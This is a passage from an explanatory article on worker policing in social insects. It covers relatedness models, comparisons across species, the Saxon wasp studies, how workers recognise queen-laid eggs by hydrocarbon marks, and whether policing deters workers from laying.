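A worker gains from policing only when *k* is greater than two. With one mate she loses 0.125, with two she breaks even, and with ten she gains 0.10. The gain stays below 0.125 however many mates the queen has, so a worker under a once-mated queen loses more by policing than any other worker can gain.

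The threshold applies only to other workers' eggs. A worker is most related to her own sons, so relatedness favours laying eggs herself while eating those of other workers. The queen gains from policing whatever the value of *k*, because she is twice as related to her own sons as to her workers' sons. But Ratnieks points out that one queen cannot inspect the brood of a honeybee colony with up to 50,000 workers. Queen policing works better in small colonies, such as those of bumblebees. Worker policing can keep up with colony size, because a colony with more potential layers also has more police.

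This argument fits honeybees well, whose queens have a *k* of ten or more, but not the European hornet. Hornet queens have a *k* of about 1.1, so a worker is related to other workers' sons by about 0.35, yet workers still eat one another's eggs. Policing must have some other benefit in this species, and biologists have proposed two.

### Saving the colony's effort

Ratnieks (1988) already allowed that policing might make a colony more productive. Workers that lay eggs do less foraging and brood care. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that in queenless colonies, where nobody polices, workers lay more eggs than the colony can rear and waste time fighting over reproduction. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, add that workers may replace the queen's female eggs with their own male eggs if they cannot tell the sex of the eggs they remove. If unchecked laying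 lowers the colony's output, a worker can gain by destroying other workers' eggs even when she is more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers.

Hammond and Keller cite a 2003 report of worker policing in a clonal ant, where workers are equally related to every mother's eggs and so have no genetic reason to prefer some over others. The obvious explanation is that policing benefits the colony in some way.

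Eating eggs may not save much labour at first. A worker whose egg is eaten has already spent time and food on it, and may lay another. Olejarz and colleagues think workers are unlikely to respond to policing by laying fewer eggs within their own lifetimes. If they are right, policing saves this labour only after many generations of selection for workers that don't try to lay. The immediate benefits would be smaller: fewer surplus larvae to feed, and a meal for the worker that eats the egg.

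Policing also takes workers' time, and they sometimes destroy queen-laid eggs by mistake. Kärcher and Ratnieks (2014) report in *Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* that honeybee workers in earlier experiments killed about 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones. They nevertheless conclude that policing is only a small burden on a honeybee colony.

Olejarz and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out how much these gains and losses matter. They imagine a new gene variant that makes workers eat other workers' eggs, and ask when it can spread from a very low frequency. In the model, *p*(*z*) is the proportion of a colony's males that are the queen's sons when a fraction *z* of the workers police, and *E*(*z*) is the colony's output of young queens and males, with *E*(0) set to one.

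While the variant is rare, two kinds of colony determine whether it spreads. In one, a queen without the variant has mated with *n* males, one of which carries it, so a fraction 1/*n* of her workers police. In the other, the queen herself has one copy and half of her workers police. If one copy is enough to make a worker police, the variant spreads when

½[*p*(1/*n*) + *p*(1/2)] × *E*(1/*n*) × *E*(1/2) > 2 − *E*(1/2) − [1 − *p*(1/*n*)] × *E*(1/*n*)

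If policing has no effect on output, every *E* equals one and the condition reduces to *p*(1/2) > *p*(1/*n*). The queen has more sons when more workers police, so this holds when 1/2 is greater than 1/*n*, or when *n* is greater than two. The model therefore gives the same threshold as the relatedness argument without calculating relatedness. When the queen has exactly two mates, the condition becomes *E*(1/2) > 1, and even a slight increase in output lets policing spread.

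Small changes in colony output can override the threshold, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the queen's share of the males is 80 per cent when a third of the workers police, 90 per cent when half do and 100 per cent when all do, and that output changes in proportion to the number of police. Policing spreads under a once-mated queen if a colony where everyone polices produces about 2.6 per cent more than a colony without police, and it fails to spread under a queen with three mates if such a colony produces about 4 per cent less. Field biologists would struggle to measure differences this small, and Olejarz and colleagues note that reliable data on how policing affects output are scarce.

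Olejarz and colleagues derive separate conditions for policing to persist once it is common, when most colonies contain many police and the rare variant is one that makes workers stop policing. Whether policing persists depends on the shape of *E*(*z*), which need not keep rising as police are added. A few police may be enough to find most of the eggs, and more could waste effort and increase the number of mistakes. Policing might then spread without becoming universal. The model assumes that policing does not change the colony's ratio of males to females, which excludes the other proposed benefit.

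### Killing males while they are cheap

Workers and queens also have conflicting interests in how much the colony invests in each sex. Under a once-mated queen, workers are three times as related to their sisters as to their brothers, so they benefit if the colony raises more females than would be best for the queen. In several ants, workers shift the ratio by killing males, and researchers have confirmed that wood ants and Argentine ants do this at the larval stage. They probably wait because they cannot tell the sex of the queen's eggs. By then the colony has already spent food on the males, and it recovers only part of that food when workers recycle the bodies.

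A worker-laid egg, however, is always male. In *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing*, Foster and Ratnieks (2001) pointed out that workers able to recognise such an egg could remove a male before the colony had invested much in it. If workers lay half the eggs and the queen lays equal numbers of each sex, only a quarter of the eggs are female. If workers want three females for every male, Foster and Ratnieks's formula implies that workers that do not police have to kill males that account for two-thirds of the colony's investment in brood. If they eat the worker-laid eggs first, half the remaining brood is female, and they need to kill males that account for only a third. If a fifth of the resources in each dead larva is lost, policing reduces the waste from about 13 per cent of the colony's output to about 7 per cent.

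In Foster and Ratnieks's full model, the result depends mainly on the fraction of resources lost when workers kill a larva. If nothing is lost, selection favours policing only when *k* exceeds two, as before. If more than about 23 per cent is lost, selection favours policing at every mating frequency, including one. Foster and Ratnieks consider a loss above 20 per cent realistic, since carnivorous insects turn only about 45 per cent of the energy they eat into new tissue. The threshold is higher if workers can put everything they recover into young queens, because killing larvae is then a more efficient way to shift the sex ratio.

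This argument depends on workers killing male larvae. The evidence that they do comes from ants, but the puzzle that prompted the model was policing in wasps. The argument also applies less well where *k* varies between colonies and workers in colonies with many fathers specialise in raising males. Those workers have little reason to kill male larvae, so policing saves them little.

### Comparing species

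Both arguments allow for policing when the queen has mated only once, but only the relatedness argument predicts that policing should become more common as *k* rises above two. Hammond and Keller tested this prediction across 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). They included only species whose workers have ovaries, and used only genetic data from colonies that had a queen to determine which males were workers' sons.

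Related species are not independent evidence. Four honeybee species may all have queens with many mates and few workers' sons because their common ancestor did. Hammond and Keller therefore used independent contrasts, a method that compares changes along separate branches of the evolutionary tree. They found no significant link between relatedness and the proportion of males that were workers' sons (*p* = 0.13), and the trend was opposite to the one predicted. Colony size made no significant difference either. In 43 of the 50 species, workers were more related to workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those 43 they produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that the drawbacks of worker reproduction probably explain most of the variation.

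Two years later, Wenseleers and Ratnieks reached the opposite conclusion from 109 species. Ratnieks's lecture slides give their main results.

| | Workers more related to queen's sons | Workers more, or equally, related to workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| Species in which workers police | 7 of 7 | 7 of 34 |
| Species in which the queen polices | 0 of 4 | 30 of 34 |
| Average share of males that are workers' sons | 0.14 per cent (15 species) | 14 per cent (75 species) |

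The links between relatedness and both worker policing and male parentage remained highly significant after they controlled for shared ancestry.

Part of the disagreement comes from sample size. Hammond and Keller had 50 species, but workers were more related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons in at most seven of them. The later study had 15 such species. When Hammond and Keller divided species simply into those above and below the relatedness threshold, they got only three independent comparisons from the evolutionary tree, though they calculated that their main analysis had a good chance of detecting a large effect. Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues replied in 2005, in *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp*, that there were still too few independent data points. They also corrected Hammond and Keller's figure for workers' sons in the German wasp, which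 was too high because the pair had overlooked signs that one colony contained the offspring of two queens.

The analyses also measured different things. Hammond and Keller looked only at whose sons became adults, while Wenseleers and Ratnieks also compiled direct evidence of who destroys eggs or attacks layers. Workers may have few sons even without policing one another, because the queen may be eating their eggs or they may not be laying any. According to the relatedness argument, workers under a once-mated queen should tolerate one another's eggs, but the queen may still eat them. The 30 species in which Hammond and Keller found few workers' sons are therefore weaker evidence against the argument than they first appear.

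The later analysis is the better test, and it makes a strong case that relatedness affects policing. It also shows that policing does not require a *k* above two, since workers police in about a fifth of the species where relatedness does not favour it. Olejarz and colleagues object that researchers count policing under a queen with many mates as evidence for the relatedness argument, but attribute policing under a once-mated queen to efficiency. This makes the argument hard to refute, because only a species whose queens have many mates and whose workers do not police would count against it, and nobody had found one by 2016.

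Wasps show why the comparisons are hard to interpret. Wenseleers and colleagues found that workers' sons made up 11 per cent of males in the red wasp, whose queens have a *k* of 1.5. In its relatives with a *k* clearly above two, the share was under 1 per cent, as the relatedness argument predicts. But the red wasp colonies in the study had an average of 57 workers, against about 1,000 in those relatives, and species with small colonies may differ in many other ways. Hammond and Keller also point out that hornets branched off early from the other vespine wasps, and that hornet workers police under a queen that usually mates once. Policing may therefore be ancestral in this group and have been lost in some later species, rather than having evolved after queens began to mate more often.

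### The Saxon wasp

Comparing colonies of one species avoids many of these problems. Some queens of the Saxon wasp, *Dolichovespula saxonica*, mate once and others two or three times. In 2000 Foster and Ratnieks reported that workers policed only in colonies whose queen had mated more than once. According to Wenseleers and colleagues, workers' sons made up 48 per cent of adult males in six colonies with once-mated queens, but 4 per cent in three with multiply mated queens. For years this was the main evidence that workers adjust their policing to relatedness in their own nest.

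But the mates of these queens had fathered unequal numbers of workers, so *k* in the multiply mated colonies was about 1.74. Their workers were still slightly more related to nephews than to brothers, so relatedness alone would not predict policing in those colonies either.

Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues repeated the test in Denmark (*Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, 2011). They collected 23 colonies, 11 of which still had a queen, and used genetic markers to identify the fathers of the workers and the mothers of the males. Workers' sons made up 33 per cent of the males in the colonies with a queen, and the share did not vary significantly with relatedness. If the correlation had been as strong as in the British colonies, a sample of 11 would have had a 96 per cent chance of detecting it. When they pooled both sets of colonies, the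 correlation almost disappeared.

The age of the nest mattered much more. Bonckaert and colleagues measured how much of the expected final comb each colony had built, and this was the only factor in their statistical model that explained a significant part of the variation. Two of the three colonies with once-mated queens were only half to two-thirds complete and had no workers' sons. In the third, which was nearly complete, half the males were workers' sons. The highest share, 64 per cent, came from a finished nest whose queen had a *k* of almost three, although the relatedness argument predicts the fewest workers' sons in such colonies.

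Cell type also mattered. Workers' sons made up 57 per cent of the males reared in small cells but only 10 per cent of those in large cells, where young queens also grow. The queen may spend more time guarding the large cells, or workers may have less to gain there because their sons would take space from sisters that could become queens. The British study had not controlled for nest stage or cell type, so a chance imbalance among nine colonies could have produced its result. Alternatively, the two populations might really differ.

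The Danish wasps did eat eggs. Workers had laid an estimated 61 to 74 per cent of the male eggs, but only about half that share of the adult males were workers' sons. Wasps in younger nests ate a higher estimated proportion of the worker-laid eggs. This fits the efficiency argument, since a young colony that raises males instead of workers slows its growth. However, workers in young nests may have laid fewer eggs than the researchers assumed, which would make the estimate too high. The genetic data also cannot distinguish policing by workers from policing by the queen, and queens of related species do eat eggs.

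The Danish study is a weaker test of the prediction that workers should police one another under multiply mated queens, because *k* averaged only 2.08 in those colonies and workers would have gained almost nothing by policing. But workers under once-mated queens should clearly have tolerated one another's eggs, and the rate of egg-eating did not differ significantly between the two kinds of colony.

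Workers may not be able to tell how often their queen has mated. Bonckaert and colleagues found that the waxy hydrocarbons on workers' bodies were no more varied in colonies with more fathers. But lack of information cannot be the whole explanation in other species. Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which the parentage of males does not follow relatedness within the species. In three of them, colonies adjust their sex ratio to relatedness, which suggests that workers can detect relatedness but do not use it when dealing with one another's eggs.

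Bonckaert and colleagues suggest that selection has adapted workers' behaviour to the average relatedness in their population. Workers would then follow the same rule in every nest, whether or not it suited their own colony. That would explain why relatedness predicts policing across 109 species but not among colonies of a single species.

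## How do workers tell a queen's egg from a worker's egg?

To police one another, workers must distinguish queen-laid eggs from worker-laid eggs in a dark nest, often within an hour or so of laying. Biologists use the egg-transfer assay to study how workers do this, and Ratnieks and Visscher's honeybee experiment was an early example. Researchers collect eggs from a colony with a queen and from a queenless colony whose workers have begun to lay, put both kinds into a test colony, and count how many of each are left after a set time.

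Methods for testing egg recognition vary. Van Zweden, Heinze and colleagues (2009), in *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals*, introduced ant eggs one at a time and watched each for 30 minutes. Moore and Liebig (2024), in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, gave groups of 20 workers ten eggs of one kind and counted the survivors after 24 hours. Both teams took the eggs from colonies unfamiliar to the test workers, so that queen-laid and worker-laid eggs were equally foreign. Handling can damage eggs, so the loss of worker-laid eggs is informative only when compared with the loss of queen-laid eggs in the same test.

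Researchers try to identify what the workers detect by coating worker-laid eggs with a substance from queens, or a synthetic copy of it, and checking whether more of the eggs survive.

### Hydrocarbons on ant and wasp eggs

In the Florida carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*, the queen of a large colony lays eggs covered in much the same hydrocarbons as her own body. These hydrocarbons include relatively short-chained compounds that worker-laid eggs lack. In *Surface hydrocarbons of queen eggs regulate worker reproduction in a social insect*, Endler, Liebig and colleagues (2004) moved hydrocarbons from queens' bodies onto worker-laid eggs, and workers then destroyed significantly fewer of them. This suggests that workers respond to the coating, but it does not show which compounds in it matter.

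Van Zweden and colleagues tested a single compound in another ant, *Pachycondyla inversa*. Queen-laid eggs carry more of a hydrocarbon called 3,11-diMeC27, a chain of 27 carbon atoms with two small side branches, than worker-laid eggs do. The researchers rolled worker-laid eggs for three minutes on glass coated with a synthetic version. In colonies that had lived in a German laboratory for at least five weeks, the treated eggs survived about as well as queen-laid eggs. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a cocoa plantation in Brazil, with colonies collected about two weeks earlier, the treatment made no difference to egg survival.

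The coating had worked equally well in both places. On the Brazilian eggs, it raised the compound's share of the hydrocarbons from about 6 to 24 per cent, above the 13 per cent on queen-laid eggs. But queen-laid eggs in the field also differed from worker-laid eggs in many other compounds, and had longer hydrocarbons on average. In the laboratory, the two kinds of egg had become so similar that adding one compound was enough to make up the difference. Van Zweden and colleagues suspect that their laboratory queens had become less fertile, since those colonies produced an average of three new workers in 35 days, against about 17 in the field. Laboratory workers were also more lenient, accepting 40 per cent of untreated worker-laid eggs, compared with 7.5 per cent in the field.

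Evidence from one of the field colonies supports the idea that workers judge an egg by its whole chemical blend. That colony's queen laid eggs that chemically resembled worker-laid eggs, and workers in the test colonies destroyed six out of ten of the queen's eggs.

The mark differs between species. Fertile females have longer hydrocarbons than other females in some ants and shorter ones in others, including *C. floridanus*. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that the marks in the common wasp are two branched hydrocarbons, 3-MeC27 and 3-MeC29. 3-MeC29 is also one of the queen pheromones that stop workers' ovaries from developing. Fire ant queens apply compounds from the venom sac that make workers tend their eggs, but *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported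 Fire Ant* (Guo, Osman and colleagues, 2026) lists these compounds as still unidentified.

### The honeybee's unidentified mark

Nobody has identified the mark in honeybees either, although policing was first demonstrated in them. The main candidate comes from Dufour's gland, which is attached to the sting apparatus. In solitary bees, its secretion mainly waterproofs the brood cells (*Dufour's gland analysis reveals caste and physiology specific signals in Bombus impatiens*). In honeybees, the gland contains hydrocarbons in both workers and queens, but queens also have long-chain esters. Early researchers found small amounts of these esters on queen-laid eggs and concluded that they were the mark, but Oi and colleagues report that later evidence pointed to other, still unknown compounds. Queen-laid and worker-laid eggs also have different hydrocarbons, but these seem to matter little for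 policing in honeybees.

Workers can make the esters too, which is a difficulty for the ester hypothesis. *The Pheromone Landscape of Apis mellifera* describes how workers that begin to lay in a queenless colony start to produce esters typical of queens in their glands. Researchers take worker-laid eggs for the assay from colonies like these, yet test colonies destroy nearly all of them. Having the esters in the gland is therefore not enough to protect a worker's eggs, perhaps because laying workers make too little ester or because little of it reaches the egg.

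Workers may also respond to the condition of the egg rather than to a substance the queen adds. *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee* (Wegener, Lorenz and Bienefeld, 2009) reports that worker-laid eggs dry out more easily and suggests that workers might recognise them that way.

### What ants know without learning

A worker could respond to a queen's mark from birth, or she could learn what eggs in her nest normally smell like and reject the rest. Moore and Liebig found evidence of both in *C. floridanus*.

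Moore and Liebig took workers that had grown up around queen-laid eggs from 44 large colonies. For nine weeks, each group received queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or no eggs. In the first test, almost no worker-laid eggs survived in any group. By the end, 77 per cent survived among workers given worker-laid eggs, compared with 24 per cent among those given queen-laid eggs and 18 per cent among those given none. Queen-laid eggs survived well throughout. Moore and Liebig had excluded 16 colonies that did not discriminate clearly in the first test, which could explain some of the rise in all three groups, but not the much greater rise among workers given worker-laid eggs.

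A further experiment began with workers that had never met an egg. The researchers took pupae from 23 colonies and kept the emerging adults away from the brood for 60 days, because workers in ordinary nests do not consistently eat worker-laid eggs until about that age. Workers that had seen no eggs accepted nearly all the eggs they were given, including 97.5 per cent of worker-laid eggs. Only workers that had lived with queen-laid eggs treated the two kinds differently, and even they let 65 per cent of worker-laid eggs survive. Workers of the same age from ordinary nests had let none survive, so experience with eggs in a dish reproduced only part of the normal behaviour.

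Workers raised with only worker-laid eggs accepted 97 per cent of queen-laid eggs the first time they met them. Moore and Liebig infer that the workers' recognition of the queen pheromone is inborn. This assumes that the workers would have rejected other unfamiliar eggs. The experiment did not include a third kind of egg to check this, so the workers may have tolerated unfamiliar eggs in general.

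Another experiment did include a third kind, from queens of a related species, *Camponotus tortuganus*, but used workers that already knew queen-laid eggs. After two weeks with one kind of egg, groups from eight colonies per treatment let the following percentages survive:

| Eggs the workers had lived with | Queen-laid, own species | Worker-laid, own species | Queen-laid, *C. tortuganus* |
|---|---|---|---|
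| Queen-laid, own species | 99 | 66 | 35 |
| Worker-laid, own species | 96 | 94 | 18 |
| Queen-laid, *C. tortuganus* | 93 | 34 | 80 |

Workers learned to accept even another species' eggs, and they tended to accept their own queens' eggs regardless of which eggs they were used to. The experiment had only eight colonies per treatment, and some of the other differences were not statistically significant.

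### Destroying whatever is unfamiliar

Moore and Liebig suggest that the ants may follow a simple rule of destroying eggs that smell unfamiliar, unless they carry the queen's pheromone. This would explain why workers treat worker-laid eggs differently as colonies grow. A young queen's eggs carry very little of the pheromone and smell much like worker-laid eggs, and workers in young colonies accept both. These workers still discriminate between eggs. In groups from 15 young colonies, 78 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived but only 12 per cent of *C. tortuganus* eggs. As the queen becomes more fertile, her eggs change, and worker-laid eggs become unfamiliar. Workers in large colonies also destroy the eggs of young queens, so the signal that protects an egg indicates high fertility rather than queen status.

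Relatedness cannot explain the change. Queens of this species mate only once, and *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, an earlier study by the same pair, points out that relatedness stays constant as the colony grows.

The rule might mean that egg-eating in this ant did not evolve as policing. Workers from large colonies seem very unlikely to lay while they have a fertile queen. Even without her they take about 60 days to start, and in earlier experiments between 32 and 58 per cent of queenless groups had laid no eggs after 160 days. If there are no worker-laid eggs to find, it is hard to see why selection would keep favouring their destruction. Recognising the colony's own brood is useful for other reasons, and workers that mistook it for food would do great damage.

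However, workers may have stopped laying because their ancestors' eggs were always eaten, in which case the rule could be a remnant of policing. The rule also fits some species better than others. Honeybee workers do lay with a queen present, and they accept queen-laid eggs from foreign colonies. In the ant *Formica fusca*, workers destroy both queen-laid and worker-laid foreign eggs more often than worker-laid eggs from their own nest. Foreign queens often invade colonies of that species, so its workers have more reason to reject foreign eggs.

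### Are the eggs already dying?

In *Egg viability and worker policing in honey bees* (2004), Pirk, Neumann and colleagues proposed that workers remove worker-laid eggs because most of these eggs are dying, which would make the removal ordinary hygiene rather than policing. They incubated eggs inside strong colonies, in mesh pockets that kept the bees out, and found that 22.8 per cent of worker-laid eggs hatched, compared with 81.0 per cent of queen-laid eggs.

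Even with these figures, egg death alone cannot explain why so few workers' sons reach adulthood. If workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs, as Visscher estimated, and the colony removed only those that were going to die, workers' sons would make up about 2 per cent of adult males. They actually make up about 0.1 per cent. Workers must therefore destroy some 95 per cent of the viable worker-laid eggs as well.

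Worker-laid eggs may also be healthier than Pirk and colleagues found. Wegener and colleagues incubated eggs at 30, 75 and 99 per cent humidity, and worker-laid eggs hatched significantly less often than queen-laid eggs only at 30 per cent. The air between combs in the middle of a brood nest is usually at about 40 per cent, which would support Pirk and colleagues' finding. But male cells are mostly at the edge of the nest, where the air is slightly more humid, and workers sometimes leave drops of water in cells. Another team that used a method like theirs got 60 per cent of worker-laid eggs to hatch.

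*Worker policing in the common wasp Vespula vulgaris* (Helanterä, Tofilski and colleagues, 2006) tested the hygiene hypothesis in a species whose colonies raise few or no workers' sons while the queen is alive. In a sample of 2,077 eggs, 68 per cent of the worker-laid eggs hatched, compared with 82 per cent of the queen-laid eggs. Fungus killed many of the eggs that did not hatch. It was more common on combs from queenless colonies, where workers probably clean less, so worker-laid eggs might hatch more often in a normal nest.

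To find out whether this gap could account for the missing sons, Helanterä and colleagues estimated how many eggs workers lay:

- A colony has about 2,042 workers in late summer. About 1.04 per cent have active ovaries, and each of these lays about 1.06 eggs a day, which makes roughly 23 eggs.
- The queen lays about 161 eggs a day, so workers lay 12.3 per cent of the total.
- Only about half the queen's eggs are male, while all the workers' eggs are, so workers lay 21.7 per cent of the male eggs.
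- After allowing for the difference in hatching, workers' sons should make up 18.6 per cent of adult males.

In a sample of 171 males, that would be about 32 workers' sons, but an earlier study had found none. The estimate is rough, partly because the laying rate comes from queenless groups, but even its lower limit of 9.4 per cent implies about 16. Helanterä and colleagues also cite a 2005 honeybee experiment by Beekman and Oldroyd in which workers left dead queen-laid eggs in place, although they should have removed them if they were cleaning. Low viability may still contribute to the loss of worker-laid eggs, but it cannot be the main reason workers destroy them.

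### Two kinds of mistake

A policing worker can err by accepting another worker's egg or by killing one of the queen's. If the two kinds of egg overlap in smell, stricter workers will accept fewer workers' eggs but kill more of the queen's.

The early honeybee experiments in which half the queen-laid eggs disappeared overstated how often workers remove these eggs by mistake, because researchers had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. When Kärcher and Ratnieks followed eggs that nobody had touched, workers removed 9.6 per cent of queen-laid eggs from male cells and 4.1 per cent from worker cells over two days of the three-day egg stage. The queen refilled 85 per cent of the emptied male cells and 61 per cent of the emptied worker cells within three days, so only about 1.5 per cent of cells of either type stayed empty for longer.

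Even a low error rate matters when the queen lays most of the eggs. Of every 100 male eggs, workers lay about seven and the queen lays the rest. If workers remove nearly all of the worker-laid eggs and 9.6 per cent of the queen's, they destroy slightly more queen-laid eggs than worker-laid ones. Policing can still benefit workers because the queen replaces most of the eggs they destroy.

Workers could reduce these mistakes by being less strict where worker-laid eggs are rare. Châline (2004), in *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*, found less policing in worker cells, where workers do not normally lay, although colonies varied widely.

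Workers can also learn to accept the wrong eggs, because repeated exposure to eggs from a foreign or parasitic queen makes ants more likely to accept them. *C. floridanus* workers accept any egg with a strong queen pheromone, which may be safe because the species has no known ant parasites.

### Why workers rarely forge the mark

A worker whose eggs passed for the queen's could have many sons, so selection should favour workers that mimic the queen's mark, if this is possible. One obstacle is the mark's complexity. In the Brazilian colonies of *P. inversa*, extra 3,11-diMeC27 did not protect worker-laid eggs, so a worker would gain nothing by overproducing that compound alone. She would have to change many compounds at once, which van Zweden and colleagues think would itself lower her fitness.

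Oliveira and colleagues showed that juvenile hormone affects a common wasp's body odour, and Oi and colleagues tested whether it also affects her eggs. They treated young workers from 13 colonies with methoprene, which mimics the hormone, or with solvent alone. A week later, they put the combs containing the workers' eggs into the part of each colony that still had the queen. The eggs of methoprene-treated workers carried more 3-MeC27 and 3-MeC29. Based on the statistical model, about 11 per cent of these eggs disappeared within a day, compared with 28 per cent of the eggs from workers given only solvent.

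Workers can therefore make at least part of the mark, but it is less certain that the mark saved the eggs. By the same model, treated workers laid about 12 times as many eggs as the controls, and there were only about 100 workers to police both combs. Those workers may have eaten a smaller share of the treated workers' eggs because there were so many of them to eat.

A shared hormone makes the egg's mark, like the queen's body odour, hard for a worker with low fertility to fake. But a highly fertile worker's eggs would acquire the mark automatically. Oi and colleagues suggest that such a worker would also smell like a queen and might be attacked, though nobody yet knows whether common wasps attack such workers. Selection could also separate the mark from the hormone's other effects. Some honeybee workers, in anarchic colonies and among Cape bees, lay eggs that escape destruction, apparently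 because the workers coat them with substances typical of queens.

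## Does policing deter workers from laying?

Egg-eating explains why honeybee workers have so few adult sons, but it does not by itself explain why so few workers lay. Perhaps laying is no longer worthwhile, because a worker who lays gives up useful work and gains almost nothing if other workers eat nearly every egg. To test this, biologists need to estimate how many workers would lay if nobody ate their eggs.

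### Laying without police

Ratnieks and Wenseleers get such an estimate from Hamilton's rule. They suppose that a colony has *e* workers that lay eggs and *w* that do all the work, and ask what happens if a worker switches from working to laying. The answer depends on three relatednesses:

- *r*s, her relatedness to her own sons
- *r*m, her relatedness to the average male that the colony rears
- *r*f, her relatedness to her sisters, some of which the colony rears as young queens

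As one of about *e* layers, she becomes the mother of a fraction 1/*e* of the males, so she gains (*r*s − *r*m)/*e* by replacing average males with sons. The colony loses 1/*w* of its workforce and rears that much less of both sexes, which costs her (*r*f + *r*m)/*w*. Laying should become more common until the gain and the cost are equal. At that point, the share of workers that lay is

*e*/(*e* + *w*) = (*r*s − *r*m)/(*r*f + *r*s)

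In a large colony without policing, the layers would swamp the queen, and nearly all the males would be workers' sons. Males then have the same genetic value as females, so a son counts as 1 rather than 0.5. The average male is a nephew, and because he gets all his genes from a sister, he counts for as much as she does. Both *r*m and *r*f therefore equal *r*, the average relatedness among workers, and the share becomes

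(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

This comes to 14 per cent of workers when the queen has mated once (*r* = 0.75), 33 per cent when she has mated twice (*r* = 0.5) and 54 per cent when she has mated ten times (*r* = 0.3).

If 54 per cent of the workers in a honeybee colony of 35,000 laid eggs, there would be almost 19,000 layers. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004), in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, point out that a honeybee worker can lay about ten eggs a day, so five workers could supply a colony that rears 50 males a day. The other layers would only be competing to produce the same males, at the expense of the colony's work.

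The estimate assumes that layers do no other work and that the colony's output falls in proportion to their number. These assumptions are roughly right for some species. Laying workers in queenless nests of the prairie yellowjacket, a North American wasp, never foraged and rarely fed larvae. In three wasp species, queenless colonies with laying workers produced 50 to 75 per cent as much as colonies of the same size with a queen. But in one ant species, competition over laying cut the time spent on brood care by only 15 per cent.

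The prediction is not very sensitive to how steeply laying reduces the colony's output. By the formula of Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, a loss twice as steep would lower the predicted share of honeybee workers that lay from 54 to 37 per cent, and a loss half as steep would raise it to 70 per cent. For the formula to match the observed share, one worker in 1,000 or fewer, each laying worker would have to reduce the colony's output by the work of hundreds of bees. Relatedness therefore cannot explain why nearly all workers abstain, though it can explain why most do.

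### When laying stops paying

Policing reduces the gains from laying but not the losses. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers and colleagues calculate how effective policing must be before no worker gains by laying and acquiescence, the restraint that policing selects for, is complete.

Suppose that a single worker starts to lay in a colony of *n* workers where only the queen has laid before. The queen lays *q* times as many male eggs as this worker, whose eggs survive at a fraction 1 − *P* of the rate of the queen's, where *P* is the effectiveness of policing. The worker therefore replaces a fraction (1 − *P*)/*q* of her brothers with sons, and gains 0.25 in relatedness each time. Her lost labour costs the colony 1/*n* of its output of brothers, related to her by 0.25, and of sisters, related to her by *r*. Laying does not pay if

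*P* > 1 − *q*(1 + 4*r*)/*n*

The threshold for policing to deter workers from laying is 97.7 per cent in the European hornet, whose colonies have 400 workers and a queen who lays as many male eggs as 2.5 workers. It is 99.8 per cent in the honeybee, whose colonies have 35,000 workers and a queen who lays as many as 25 workers. Larger colonies need stricter policing because losing one worker's labour hardly affects them.

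Weaker policing has surprisingly little effect in this model. About 19 per cent of hornet workers should lay without any policing, about 15 per cent if police destroy 90 per cent of worker-laid eggs, and 11 per cent if they destroy 95 per cent. The share then drops steeply, to about 5 per cent at 97 per cent effectiveness and zero just above that. This is because, while workers' sons still make up most of the males, a laying worker competes mainly with other laying workers, whose eggs are just as likely to be destroyed. Policing deters her only once it is strict enough to make the queen her main competitor.

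### Ten species compared

If policing deters workers, fewer of them should lay in species where policing is more effective. Ratnieks and Wenseleers tested this prediction in a study published in 2006, using nine wasp species and the honeybee, the only species for which they had figures for relatedness, policing and the proportion of workers that lay.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers measured *P* in two ways. First, they compared the survival of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs in egg-transfer trials and similar tests. In honeybee trials, 0.67 per cent of worker-laid eggs and 45 per cent of queen-laid eggs were left after 24 hours, which makes *P* about 98.5 per cent. Second, they compared workers' share of the male eggs with their sons' share of the adult males. Red wasp workers laid about 36 per cent of the male eggs but produced only 11 per cent of the adult males, so their eggs survived about 22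 per cent as often as the queen's, and *P* was 78 per cent. Egg-survival trials in the same species gave 67 per cent. For the four species with both measures, they used the average.

A worker counted as reproductive if her largest egg cell was at least half the size of a mature egg. More effective policing went with a lower percentage of reproductive workers in queenright colonies (correlation −0.94), and the relationship remained highly significant after correction for shared ancestry.

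| Species | Relatedness among workers | *P* | Workers with active ovaries, queenright | Workers with active ovaries, queenless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, more workers had active ovaries in species whose workers were more closely related (a correlation of 0.82). One would expect the reverse if workers abstained from laying only to help their relatives. In queenless colonies, where policing stops, fewer workers had active ovaries in species whose workers were more closely related (a correlation of −0.79).

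The model of Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues accounts for both results. Low relatedness gives workers a stronger incentive to lay, but also a stronger incentive to police. Policing can outweigh the incentive to lay in a queenright colony, but only the incentive to lay remains in a queenless one. Davies and Gardner (2018) support the underlying link between relatedness and voluntary restraint. An earlier genetic model had found no consistent effect of single mating on worker sterility, but when they relaxed some of its assumptions, they found that single mating favours workers who abstain from laying to help their relatives.

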